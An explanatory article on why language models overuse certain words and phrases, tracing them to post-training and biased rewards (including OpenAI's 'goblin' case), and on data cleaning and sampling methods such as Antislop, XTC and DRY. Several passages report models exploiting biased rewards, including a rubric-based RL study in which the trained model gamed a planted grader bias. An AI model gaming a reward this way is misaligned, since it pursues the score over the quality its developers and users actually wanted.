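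In 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, Juzek and Ward (*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, 2024) identified 21 words that became much more common between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 also overused when writing abstracts. These words were far rarer in scientific preprints, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so pre-training data is an unlikely cause.

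Juzek and Ward also tested the popular theory that "delve" comes from the English of the people who rate answers for AI companies, particularly Nigerian English. They found no variety of English in which the 21 words were especially common. But most of their samples had only about a million words per variety, so a rare word would appear only a few times in each.

They then measured how predictable human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them were to two versions of Llama 2, using a surprise score that is lower for more predictable text. The base model's scores were about equal, at 1.616 for the human text and 1.633 for ChatGPT's. The chat version's score was clearly lower for ChatGPT's text (0.886) than for the human text (1.051). This suggests that the difference comes from post-training, but the scores cover whole abstracts, so it might have little to do with "delve".

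Juzek and Ward (2025) counted words directly in a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model and had both continue the text. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version, and 813 of those were also more frequent in its output than in the human-written second halves. Someone without a good human baseline can therefore get a similar list by comparing against the base model instead.

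The exact increases are less useful. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, or more than 8,000%, but the base model's text contained the word only once. "Radar" was also on the list because a few abstracts were about radar and only the tuned version kept using the word.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because the tuned model had also been through supervised fine-tuning. Juzek and Ward still consider preference training the most plausible cause, since they know of no evidence that instruction tuning makes models overuse words.

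Which stage of post-training reduces output diversity most depends on the data, so a developer shouldn't assume that it is preference training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 versions of OLMo 3 on 15 tasks, measuring how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The "Think" models learned from reasoning traces written by two teacher models. For them, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and preference training with DPO removed only another 4%. The "Instruct" models, whose fine-tuning data came from more sources, were 38% below the base after supervised fine-tuning and lost a further 23% in DPO.

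These figures measure variety of meaning, not repetition of phrases. When the Think models wrote stories, their vocabulary became more varied even as the stories became more alike. A developer tracing a particular phrase therefore has to count it at each checkpoint.

Some of the sameness exists before post-training. Li and colleagues had four checkpoints of a larger OLMo model continue stories from *The New Yorker* and measured how unevenly each continuation moved from topic to topic. Human writers linger on one subject and then jump to another. The base model's pace was 8% less uneven than the human writers', and the gap grew to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. Part of that increase could come from the prompt, because the base model saw only the story while the tuned models were also instructed to continue it.

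### How a slight preference becomes a tic

If preference training is responsible for the overused words, someone or something must have preferred answers that contain them. Juzek and Ward tested whether people prefer such answers. They had Llama write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts and discarded any that contained notorious AI words such as "delve". For 30 abstracts, they paired a version with many of the words that tuning had promoted with one of similar length that had few.

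The researchers recruited 400 people, mostly from African countries, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After they excluded people who failed attention checks or answered too fast, 4,039 ratings remained. Raters chose the version with more of the promoted words 52.4% of the time.

A preference this small could still matter, because training can amplify it. In the standard mathematical model of preferences, a 52.4% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. At the optimum of preference training, the odds of the favored answer are multiplied by exp(0.096/β), where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 2.6. If β is 0.02, they rise by a factor of about 120. (Both values of β are only for illustration.)

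The preference is less certain than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20. They also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but its significance test compares 52.4% with zero instead of 50%, which would mean no preference. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49.3% to 55.5%, which includes 50%.

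The result for "nuanced" also fits the theory poorly. Its frequency rose more than any other word's in the tuned model, yet raters chose the word-rich version only 46.6% of the time when that version contained it. Juzek and Ward suspect that the word has become conspicuous, as "delve" did. If so, today's raters can't tell us much about what raters liked when Meta trained the model.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) look for a more general bias. In *Verbalized Sampling*, they argue that people favor familiar, predictable text, and that this makes tuned models repeat themselves. They write the rating of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as

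*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*_true(*x*, *y*) + α log π_ref(*y* | *x*) + ε(*x*).

Here *r*_true is how useful the answer really is, π_ref is the probability that the base model assigns to it, and ε is noise. If α is positive, raters reward an answer for being predictable as well as for being useful.

The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rate answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, so correctness could not explain any link between helpfulness and predictability. α was well above zero with both base models, at 0.57 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 for GLM 4.5.

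Training a model on such ratings has the optimum

π*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *x*)^γ · exp(*r*_true(*x*, *y*)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

When several answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them, and only the exponent γ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a base model names its heroine Elara 50% of the time, Nadia 30% and Freya 20%, and the choice of name doesn't affect the story's quality. If γ is 4, training changes these probabilities to about 87%, 11% and 2%, even if no rater especially likes the name "Elara".

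The evidence for this account has gaps. Raters may have preferred one of two equally correct answers because it was written more clearly. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that very improbable text tends to be worse. The estimates of α also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't be inserted directly into the formula to predict how repetitive a model will become.

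A bigger problem is that sharpening favors whatever was already likely under the base model. This explains why one name might replace the others, but not why a rare name would become common. "Nuanced" appeared once in the base Llama's continuations, and sharpening alone should have made it rarer still. The bias may help narrow a model's choices, but the unusual words probably come from another source, such as example answers written by an older model.

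### Scoring answers with and without the phrase

Developers who have the reward model can test whether it favors a phrase. They can take answers that contain the phrase, replace only that phrase with an ordinary alternative, and score both versions. If the originals score higher on average, the reward model favors the phrase.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a fuller version of this test. It pairs answers to the same question that differ in one stylistic feature, then compares how strongly that feature correlates with the reward model's choices and with people's. A feature that the reward model favors much more than people do is a likely source of unwanted behavior. The comparison is imperfect because people may notice a feature more easily when it is the only difference between two answers than when it appears in ordinary training data.

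*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides direct experimental evidence that a biased reward can also change a model's wording. Researchers planted a bias toward certain wording in the model that graded answers, and kept an unbiased grader for comparison. On both datasets, the model being trained learned to exploit the bias. After a certain point, its biased score kept rising while its unbiased score stalled or fell.

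The same researchers planted biases toward formatting, tone and self-praise. In two of the eight combinations of bias and dataset, the model never exploited the bias. They suspect that the rewarded behavior was too rare in the model's answers for training to reinforce it. If they are right, a reward mostly amplifies behaviors that a model already shows occasionally.

Many developers now use language models as raters, which raises the worry that each generation of judges will favor predictable text more than the last. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* finds that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but hardly increases how much it favors predictable writing as a judge. A judge can still have a strong bias from the start, so developers need to test it like any other reward.

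### The goblins

The best-documented case of a reward producing a tic comes from OpenAI, which published its account in April 2026. The company first investigated in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overly familiar. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in a check of verbal tics. Since the launch, use of "gremlin" had risen by 52% and use of "goblin" by more than three times as much, but neither increase seemed alarming.

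Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected examples that users reported, including "ovens are filthy little goblins" and "Brutal little goblin of a dynamic". This time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT let users choose. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

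The model mentioned goblins partly because the Nerdy system prompt told it to be playful and to undercut pretension. But these mentions had been increasing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was also contributing. It used Codex to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

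This comparison is less strict than swapping a single word, because answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favor playfulness. OpenAI's account also gives the share of datasets in which the creature answers scored higher, but not how much higher.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also began mentioning goblins more often without it. OpenAI found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions during training, though from a lower starting point without the prompt. Reusing the model's answers as fine-tuning data could then carry the habit into later models.

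OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. Filtering required judgment because most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, so its mentions of goblins don't show whether the data filter works. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, even when OpenAI excluded GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers from the comparison. This would be expected if GPT-5.5 had learned the habit from its training data.

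The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction that OpenAI added for GPT-5.5 in Codex. The instruction bans mentions of goblins, the related creatures that OpenAI had found, and all "other animals or creatures" unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the rule was in a document OpenAI had posted on GitHub. Wired broke the story the day before OpenAI published its explanation.

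The instruction is much broader than the tic because it covers every animal, and a model that applies it too strictly might avoid a good comparison to a beaver. It was also only a patch for Codex, so it didn't reduce mentions of goblins elsewhere.

An outsider could easily have missed the problem. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes about an hour of testing the GPT series in which ordinary one-message chats never produced a goblin. When asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never answered "goblin", but GPT-5.2 did five times. Ten answers are too few to measure a tic, and most users didn't run into it by asking about creatures. OpenAI had an advantage because it could count words across all of ChatGPT's traffic.

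OpenAI's account ends before the release of any model trained from the start on the filtered data and without the creature reward. Testing the repair would require counting creature words in such a model's output, with no instruction against using them. Even a low count wouldn't separate the effect of filtering the data from that of removing the reward, because OpenAI did both.

### Cleaning the data or changing the reward

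The simplest repair is to drop every document that contains the phrase. In OLMo 3's case, this would remove less than 4% of the post-training stories. But the list of 11 words includes "baker" and "mayor", which are at least as common in novels as in those stories, so filtering for all 11 would also delete many normal stories. It makes more sense to filter only words that are rare in human writing, such as "Elara", and to read a sample of what the filter removes.

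A gentler option is to rebalance the data so that the phrase is less common but still present. If a share *p* of the documents contains the phrase and the target share is *q*, the developer should keep a fraction

*k* = *q*(1 − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *q*))

of the documents with the phrase and all of the others. For example, 10.9% of the stories in OLMo 3's RL data contain one of the 11 words. To bring this down to the 3.0% in the supervised data, *k* is about 0.25, so the developer would keep about 94 of the 370 stories.

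When developing Llama 3 in 2024, Meta identified overused phrases, including apologies, and balanced the share of fine-tuning examples that contained them. Rebalancing suits phrases like "I'm sorry" that a model should sometimes use.

The lighthouse study gives reason not to expect too much from rebalancing the data. OLMo's output contains "Elara" 61 times as often as its post-training stories do. Halving the name's frequency in the data might halve it in the output or barely change it. A developer can test this with little compute by training two LoRA adapters on the same base model, one on the original data and one on the rebalanced data, and counting the phrase in each one's output. The same experiment, with the 3,053 stories left out, would test Hamilton and Mimno's suspicion about the lighthouse keepers.

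Rewriting a phrase keeps the rest of the document. A short program can replace every "Elara" in a story with the same name, drawn at random from a long list. Phrases such as "voice barely above a whisper" are harder to replace because the new wording has to fit the sentence. A language model can do this, but it may add phrases that it overuses, and rewritten text can still carry hidden traits of the model that wrote it. The developer should therefore make a new fingerprint of the rewritten data before using it.

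Sometimes the problem is that too much of the data comes from the same few models. OLMo 3's Instruct models offer some evidence that more varied sources help. Their supervised fine-tuning started from a Think model that had already lost most of its diversity, and used data from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues found that this fine-tuning restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity across tasks. The new data also differed in other ways, such as leaving out the reasoning traces, so the variety of sources may not explain the whole recovery.

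For preference data, the relevant measure is instead how often the phrase appears in preferred answers compared with rejected ones. If it occurs in 10% of the preferred answers and 6% of the rejected ones, developers could fix this by removing it from the whole dataset, or by dropping enough pairs in which only the preferred answer contains it to make the two rates equal. Juzek and Ward suggest this kind of balancing after collection, or hiring a more diverse group of raters, but they didn't test either. Developers can also add pairs that penalize the phrase, although this retrains the model rather than cleaning its data.

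If the reward favors the phrase, the developer should fix the reward before cleaning the data. Otherwise, the next round of reinforcement learning will produce more answers with the phrase, and reusing those answers will put it back into the data. The developer also needs to clean the data if older answers with the phrase are still in the fine-tuning set, so OpenAI had good reason to change both the reward and the data.

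### Model-favored names on the web

Cleaning post-training data doesn't stop overused names from returning through pre-training, because people publish model output on the web. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, studied the names that models give to fictional experts. When asked 30 times for one expert, Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, used "Elena Vasquez" in about two-thirds of its answers. When asked for two, it paired her with "Marcus Chen" 23% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash used "Aris Thorne" in 93% of its answers when asked for one expert, and the highest rate for GPT's most common name, "Elara Voss", was 23%.

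Later Claude models use these names less. Elena Vasquez fell to 6% in Sonnet 4.6, which is only two of the 30 answers collected per model, and the pair disappeared. Brzozowski and Chung take this as evidence that Anthropic suppressed the names, but their only evidence is the falling rates, which a change in training data could also have caused. The decline was also uneven. Elena Vasquez was at 6% in Sonnet 4.5 but back at 30% in Opus 4.5, a model from a different line.

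By then the names had spread well beyond chatbots. Brzozowski and Chung searched the web for Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen and found them presented as volcano experts, clinic staff and satisfied customers. Because they searched for those specific names, their results can't show how common this is.

Their evidence from Zenodo, an open research repository that CERN runs, is stronger. They searched it for two journals that don't exist and found 1,655 fake papers. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, even though the search didn't include her name. On ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists, pages combining surnames that models favor reached 62 a month in April 2026, while pages for a comparison group of ordinary surnames stayed between 2 and 11.

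A few thousand fake papers on Zenodo are unlikely to change a model that trains on billions of documents. Their false dates are a bigger concern for anyone trying to keep machine-written text out of a dataset. The papers are dated 2020 to 2023, but Zenodo registered 99% of them in March and April 2026. Anyone who keeps only papers dated before ChatGPT's release, whether for training data or a human baseline, would include some of them. The registration date is the better filter because the uploader can't change it.

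Names can also pass from one model to another without going through the web. Brzozowski and Chung began their study after a related project found a "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" in models fine-tuned on text generated by Claude Sonnet. The project compared each fine-tuned model's token probabilities with those of the original model and exaggerated the differences to show what fine-tuning had added. The name appeared in models trained on five unrelated subjects. Counting the names in the generated text could have revealed it before any of the models were trained.

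## Suppressing phrases while the model writes

People who can't change a model's training can still suppress a phrase while the model writes. Their options depend on how much access they have to the model. Someone using a commercial chatbot can change the prompt, pick the best of several answers or have an answer rewritten. Some services also let users lower the scores of particular tokens. Anyone running an open model on their own computer can read the token probabilities and rewind the text. None of these methods changes the weights, so the phrase comes back when someone turns the suppression off.

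### Instructions

The cheapest method is to tell the model to avoid the phrase, as OpenAI did with goblins. Boggia tested this in Italian on "not X but Y" and similar constructions, again using Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each model wrote about four topics in each of three genres, once from a neutral prompt and once from the same prompt with an extra line. The line told the model to write affirmatively and avoid constructions such as "Non è X. È Y" ("It isn't X. It's Y"). Rates are per 10,000 words:

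| Genre | Neutral prompt | With instruction | Reduction | *p*-value | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% | 0.03 | about 14 |
| Argumentative essays | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% | 0.004 | about 12 |
| Promotional texts | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% | 0.43 | not measured |

Each condition had only 12 texts per genre, so even the 48% drop in promotional texts could easily be due to chance. Only the essay result would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for running three tests.

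Boggia's conclusion that the instruction brought the models back to roughly the human rate holds only for the average, since no single model was close to that rate. Sonnet and Opus stopped using the figure entirely, while Haiku's rate fell by about half. If the three models' texts were about equally long, Haiku's rate must still have been around 33 in speeches and 52 in essays. The human rates are also rough, since the one for essays comes from a single author, Cesare Beccaria.

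Telling a model to avoid a single construction is an easy case. Paech and colleagues warn that telling it to avoid a list of words has limited effect and may backfire, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. Instructions also work poorly against overused character names.

### Choosing among drafts and rewriting

Another option, called best-of-*n* selection, is to generate several drafts of an answer and keep the one with the fewest slop phrases. When Boggia did this with six drafts per answer, the rate of "not X but Y" and similar constructions fell from 59.9 to 20.9 per 10,000 words. The rate fell from 22.5 to zero in speeches, but only from 75.0 to 29.1 in essays. Each genre had just two prompts, and Boggia ran no significance test.

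The same detector chose the drafts and scored the result, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it was. Since the detector misses about half of the real corrections in Italian, it may have chosen some drafts only because their corrections took a form it doesn't recognize.

Best-of-*n* selection works for one phrase in a short text but not for a long banlist. If a share *q* of a model's answers is free of banned phrases, the chance that at least one of *n* independent answers is clean is

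1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* at 30% and six drafts, the chance is 88%. But if the banlist has thousands of entries, and a typical story contains ten of them, occurring independently, only about one story in 22,000 will contain none. Selection can then find a story with fewer slop phrases, but rarely one with none.

Rewriting is more thorough. Boggia used a second pass to recast each draft in affirmative form, and the rate fell to zero in all three genres. That is below the human rate, so readers might find the speeches oddly flat. A gentler approach is to rewrite only some of the hits. If a speech uses the figure 60 times per 10,000 words and the human rate is 14, rewriting about three-quarters of the hits would bring the speech close to the human rate.

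Rewriting can also change the meaning. For example, a purely affirmative version of "This is not a cure" might lose information. Boggia recommends checking that the content survives, but the rewriting test's results include only how often the figure appeared.

### Banning tokens

Some services accept a logit bias, a number the service adds to a chosen token's logit before sampling. Adding *b* multiplies the token's odds relative to every other token by exp(*b*). A bias of −2 cuts the odds to about a seventh, and a bias of −100 effectively bans the token.

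The text-adventure game AI Dungeon once used logit biases to let players ban words from their stories. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* gives the example of "suddenly", which some players banned because it tended to come just before their character died. Even this one word required three bans, because GPT-3's vocabulary contained it in three forms that differed in capitalization and spacing.

Words made of several tokens are much harder to ban. If "catatonic" is made of "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that token. Banning "atonic" is no better, because the model has already written "cat" and has to finish the word some other way. Banning the first token of a phrase such as "voice barely above a whisper" would block "voice", which most stories need.

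The damage grows with the length of the list. Paech and colleagues banned the first token of each entry on a list of 8,000 patterns, using a logit bias of −100. The writing score of gemma-3-12b fell from about 68 out of 100 to 28, and its output had heavy repetition, misspellings and incoherent passages. Sukino, who publishes a banlist of clichés for role-play chats, warns people not to use the list with software that can ban only single tokens, because doing so will break the model.

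AI Dungeon has since dropped its banned-words feature. AI Dungeon's *About Banned Words* explains that newer models don't support logit biases and directs players to written instructions instead.

### How the Antislop sampler works

The Antislop Sampler avoids the "catatonic" problem by waiting until the whole phrase has appeared. It works like this:

1. The model writes a token, and the program stores it along with the probabilities of the alternatives at that position.
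2. The program searches the text for banned words and phrases.
3. If it finds one, it deletes the text back to the start of the phrase. This is backtracking.
4. It multiplies the probability of the phrase's first token by 10^(−10*s*), where *s* is a strength between 0 and 1 that the user chooses.
5. It removes tokens that are now too improbable, using a filter called min-p.
6. It draws a new token from what remains, and the model continues from there.
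7. If the same token wins again, the program lets the phrase through and ignores it at that position. Otherwise it could go on deleting and rewriting the same phrase forever.

With this method, the model can still write "cat" as the start of "catalog" or "category", and the program intervenes only if the model completes "catatonic". The program also matches only whole words, so a ban on "cat" doesn't affect "cation".

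Min-p sets its cutoff relative to the most probable token. A token with probability *p*ᵢ stays in the running only if

*p*ᵢ ≥ *p*_min × max(*p*ⱼ),

where max(*p*ⱼ) is the highest probability at that position. Suppose *p*_min is 0.1. If the top token has a probability of 0.9, the others need at least 0.09. If the top token has only 0.2, they need just 0.02. The filter is therefore strict when the model is confident and lenient when many words would fit.

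*Turning Up the Heat* (2025), which introduced min-p, reports that min-p improves the quality and variety of text. Schaeffer (2026) disputes this. In a test of nine models on math word problems, four samplers performed about equally well once each had been tuned the same amount. The dispute matters little for Antislop, which only needs some filter to keep nonsense out of the replacements.

### Soft bans and the word "tapestry"

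Any strength below 1 is a soft ban, which discourages a phrase but permits it when the model has no good alternative. In an example from Paech and colleagues, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the banlist, with strength *s* = 0.2 and *p*_min = 0.1. The model writes "The art of Tapestry", where "Tapestry" had a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", had 0.0005.

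The program goes back and multiplies the probability of "Tapestry", 0.99, by 10⁻², which gives 0.0099. "Tapestry" is still the most probable token, so the cutoff is a tenth of its new probability, 0.00099. "Mural" falls below the cutoff, leaving only "Tapestry", so the essay keeps its subject.

At a strength of 0.4, the program multiplies 0.99 by 10⁻⁴ instead, which gives 0.000099. "Mural" is now the more probable of the two and sets the cutoff at 0.00005. Both tokens pass, and "Mural" is about five times as likely to win. Here are the results for several strengths, counting only these two tokens:

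| Strength *s* | Reduced probability of "Tapestry" | Chance of "Tapestry" | Chance of "Mural" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0099 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.00099 | 66% | 34% |
| 0.4 | 0.000099 | 17% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.0000099 | 0% | 100% |

In practice, "Tapestry" would be chosen less often than this at the higher strengths, because the remaining 0.95% of the probability belongs to other tokens, many of which could also pass the filter.

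The model goes from always choosing "Tapestry" to always choosing "Mural" between strengths of about 0.23 and 0.43. The scale is logarithmic, so a small adjustment can turn mild discouragement into a full ban.

### How well the sampler works

Paech and colleagues tested the sampler on gemma-3-12b with banlists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns, using 1,000 writing prompts for each. At full strength, the sampler removed all the banned patterns and slightly improved writing scores at all three sizes.

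GPT-5 gave those scores using a rubric that covered spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency of tense and perspective, repetition and overall quality. Such a rubric is good for detecting incoherent text, so the collapse under token banning is convincing. The evidence for the small improvement under the sampler is much weaker, because nobody checked whether human readers would notice it. Paech and colleagues call for repeating the evaluation with human raters.

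They also tested whether a user could still get a banned phrase by asking for it. They prompted the model for a 500-word story containing the phrase exactly three times. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of banned phrases from ordinary writing but fully allowed them when the prompt required them.

This seems to conflict with the tapestry example, in which the same strength makes "Mural" the more likely word. The difference is probably how certain the model is. With *p*_min at 0.1 and a strength of 0.4, a banned token is guaranteed to be chosen only if every alternative has a probability below about 0.00001. A direct instruction to use a phrase may make the model that certain, but a request for an essay on a related subject often won't. Anyone using soft bans should therefore also test prompts that call for a banned word without quoting it.

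If every coherent replacement is also banned, the software lets the phrase through by default. Users can change a setting to force a replacement instead, and the software then turns off its filters one by one until it finds a token that isn't banned. This removes more phrases but may make sentences stranger.

### Banning sentence patterns

The sampler can also ban text that matches a regular expression, so it can handle constructions such as "It's not X, it's Y". It searches the whole text so far and backtracks to the start of the earliest match. In a test with the small model Qwen3-4B, the rate of this construction fell to zero.

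The zero doesn't include versions that the expressions miss, and the sampler also rewrites ordinary sentences that match them by accident.

The ban can also reverse a claim, because the expressions start matching at the negation, such as "not" or "wasn't", and the sampler discourages that token. Suppose the model writes "The drug was not effective. It was harmful". The sampler returns to "not", and the most probable replacement might be "effective". This hardly matters in fiction, but a person should check factual text after using such a ban.

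### The cost in speed

Every backtrack throws away text the model has already written, and with a long banlist this can happen hundreds of times in one story. Paech and colleagues measured 69% lower throughput with 1,000 banned patterns and 96% lower with 8,000. The same amount of text therefore took about 3 times as long to generate with 1,000 patterns and 25 times as long with 8,000.

The paper describes these figures as a worst case, since few people need to ban 8,000 patterns. The faster version generates text in chunks and looks for banned phrases only after each chunk, which wastes more work than checking every token would. Building the sampler into the software that runs the model should reduce the loss.

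Shorter lists are already practical on home computers. KoboldCpp, a program for running models locally, added the feature in version 1.76, with a limit of 48 phrases. The text appears with a slight delay because the program holds back the latest words in case it needs to delete them. The delay grows with the length of the longest banned phrase.

ExLlamaV2, another program for running models, has a similar option. An example in its documentation bans the string "make it drink" after the opening "You can lead a horse to water". According to Paech and colleagues, these bans are absolute, so if "tapestry" is banned, the model can't use the word even when a user asks for an essay on tapestries.

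### XTC and DRY

Two other samplers often come up in discussions of slop, although neither uses a banlist. XTC ("Exclude Top Choices") sometimes removes the most probable tokens so that the model outputs a less likely one. DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself") lowers the probability of tokens that would repeat a sequence already in the text.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann (as p-e-w) first proposed XTC in *Exclude Top Choices (XTC)* (2024) as a way to break writing clichés. The usual samplers remove improbable tokens or flatten all the probabilities, which does little about a cliché that is the model's first choice. As described in *XTC* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026), the program lists all tokens with at least a certain probability, such as 10%, at each step. If there are two or more, it removes all of them except the least probable, with a probability the user sets.

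In the earlier example, Elara has a probability of 84%, Nadia 11% and Freya 4%. With a threshold of 10%, only Elara and Nadia are above it, so XTC removes Elara, the more likely of the two. Nadia's probability rises to 73% and Freya's to 27%. If XTC does this half the time, Elara and Nadia each appear in about 42% of stories, and Freya in 16%.

But if Elara had a 95% probability and Nadia 4%, only Elara would reach the threshold and XTC would do nothing. It therefore misses the names and phrases to which a model gives the highest probability, which are some of the worst tics. It also removes good words, because it doesn't account for which words a model overuses.

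In a human study of XTC, 150 paid raters compared pairs of responses from Gemma 3 27B. They preferred the XTC version for creativity in 62.3% of comparisons and the ordinary version in 21.0%, with the rest tied. They rated the XTC version equal or better in quality in 84.4% of comparisons. The study didn't count slop phrases, so it doesn't show whether XTC reduces them.

XTC can also make a model follow instructions less well. In a test with Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points when XTC was active half the time. Raising the temperature setting, which flattens all the probabilities, lowered accuracy by 8.8 points for a similar gain in variety. But the test didn't include the stronger setting used for the text the human raters saw, where XTC was active at every opportunity.

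DRY addresses loops, in which a model starts repeating its own text word for word. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, define its penalty as follows. Before each token, the program checks whether the last few tokens have already appeared in the same order earlier in the text. If the match is *n* tokens long, the program lowers the logit of the token that came next on that earlier occasion by

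λβ^(*n* − *L*),

provided that *n* is at least *L*. With the settings from the study (λ = 0.8, β = 1.75 and *L* = 2), a match of four tokens lowers the logit by 2.45, which cuts the token's odds to about a twelfth. A match of eight tokens cuts them to about one ten-billionth.

Suppose a story already contains the phrase "voice barely above a whisper". If the model writes "voice barely above a" again, and each word is one token, DRY makes "whisper" much less likely. But DRY compares a text only with itself, so a thousand stories could each contain the phrase once without triggering a penalty at "whisper".

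DRY works well for its real purpose, which is reducing repetition within a text. In tests with three small models, it cut the share of tokens that continued a repeated sequence of four or more tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. Random changes to token scores, made equally often, had almost no effect. DRY also left Llama 3 70B's results on math and general knowledge unchanged, while a strict ban on repeating any four-token sequence lowered the model's score on math word problems from 92.1% to 81.2%.

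DRY adds less than 3% to the time per token, even with 128,000 tokens of context. It ignores matches that run across line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, which is one reason it does little damage. With this exception, it penalized tokens needed for tables and dialogue in 1.2% of steps, compared with 28.4% without it.

Allen Roush and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv co-wrote the papers on min-p, Antislop, XTC and DRY. Schaeffer's results for min-p are a good reason for independent tests of the other three.

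### What backtracking does to the rest of the text

Removing a phrase changes how often everything else appears. When a sampler removes a token at a single step and rescales the others so that their probabilities sum to one, the odds among the remaining tokens stay the same. If "soft" was three times as likely as "flat" before, it still is. Weidmann and colleagues prove that, for a given set of removed tokens, this rescaling changes the distribution as little as possible under KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

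The ideal way to ban a phrase would be to generate complete texts and discard every one that contains it, which would preserve the relative frequencies of the clean texts. This is impractical with a long banlist because almost every text contains something on the list. Backtracking takes much less computation, but it changes the relative frequencies of whole texts.

Here is an example with invented numbers. After "Her voice was", a model writes "barely" 60% of the time, "soft" 30% and "flat" 10%. After "barely", it writes "above a whisper" 80% of the time and "audible" 20%. We ban "barely above a whisper" completely and compare three methods:

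| Her voice was … | No ban | Discard whole texts | Backtrack | Ban the token "barely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| barely above a whisper | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| barely audible | 12% | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| soft | 30% | 58% | 66% | 75% |
| flat | 10% | 19% | 22% | 25% |

Token banning eliminates the harmless phrase "barely audible". Backtracking keeps it, but it appears half as often as it would if we discarded whole texts, because the sampler suppresses "barely" when it goes back. A failed attempt can then end in "soft" or "flat" but not in "barely audible". Harmless phrases that start like a banned one therefore become less common relative to everything else.

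Backtracking also leaves the text before the phrase unchanged. Suppose half of a model's stories reach "Her voice was" and the other half have "She shrugged" at that point, with no banned phrase afterward. Discarding every story that contains a banned phrase would reduce the first group to about 34% of those left, because many of its stories contain the cliché. With backtracking, the first group stays at 50%. Characters still speak very quietly just as often, and only the wording changes.

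The phrase that replaces a banned one may not be much better. Paech and colleagues cite research on machine translation in which models got around word bans with small spelling changes or related forms of the same word. A model that can't write "barely above a whisper" may write "hardly more than a whisper" instead, and if it does so in every story, the new phrase becomes overused too.

### Choosing a method

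For a commercial chatbot with one or two annoying constructions, the best first step is an instruction to avoid them. It takes almost no effort, and counting the construction in perhaps fifty answers with and without the instruction will show whether it works for that model. Boggia's results for Haiku and Opus show that the same instruction can be too weak for one model and too strong for another.

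If the instruction isn't enough, rewriting suits texts that a person will read before publication anyway. It takes one extra pass, while best-of-six selection takes five extra drafts. Selection is better for short texts whose exact meaning matters, because it doesn't alter the drafts.

Token bans make sense only for a single token that is rarely needed, such as an emoji. They are a poor way to ban phrases, even if the list is short.

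For an open model, backtracking is the most reliable way to remove specific phrases. A list of a few dozen phrases reviewed by a person is a better start than an automatically generated list of 8,000, because it slows the model less and is less likely to contain ordinary words such as "nodded". A soft ban is the safer default, and a full ban is best kept for strings that nobody will ever want. The strength of a soft ban needs testing on the model being used, because the useful range can be narrow.

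DRY is worth adding if the model repeats itself within a long text, and XTC if its stories are too predictable in general. Both can run alongside a banlist but don't replace it.

Backtracking may be too slow for a service that generates text for many users. In that case, the developer can run the sampler for a limited time and use its corrections to train the model to avoid the phrases on its own.

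## Training a model to stop using the phrases

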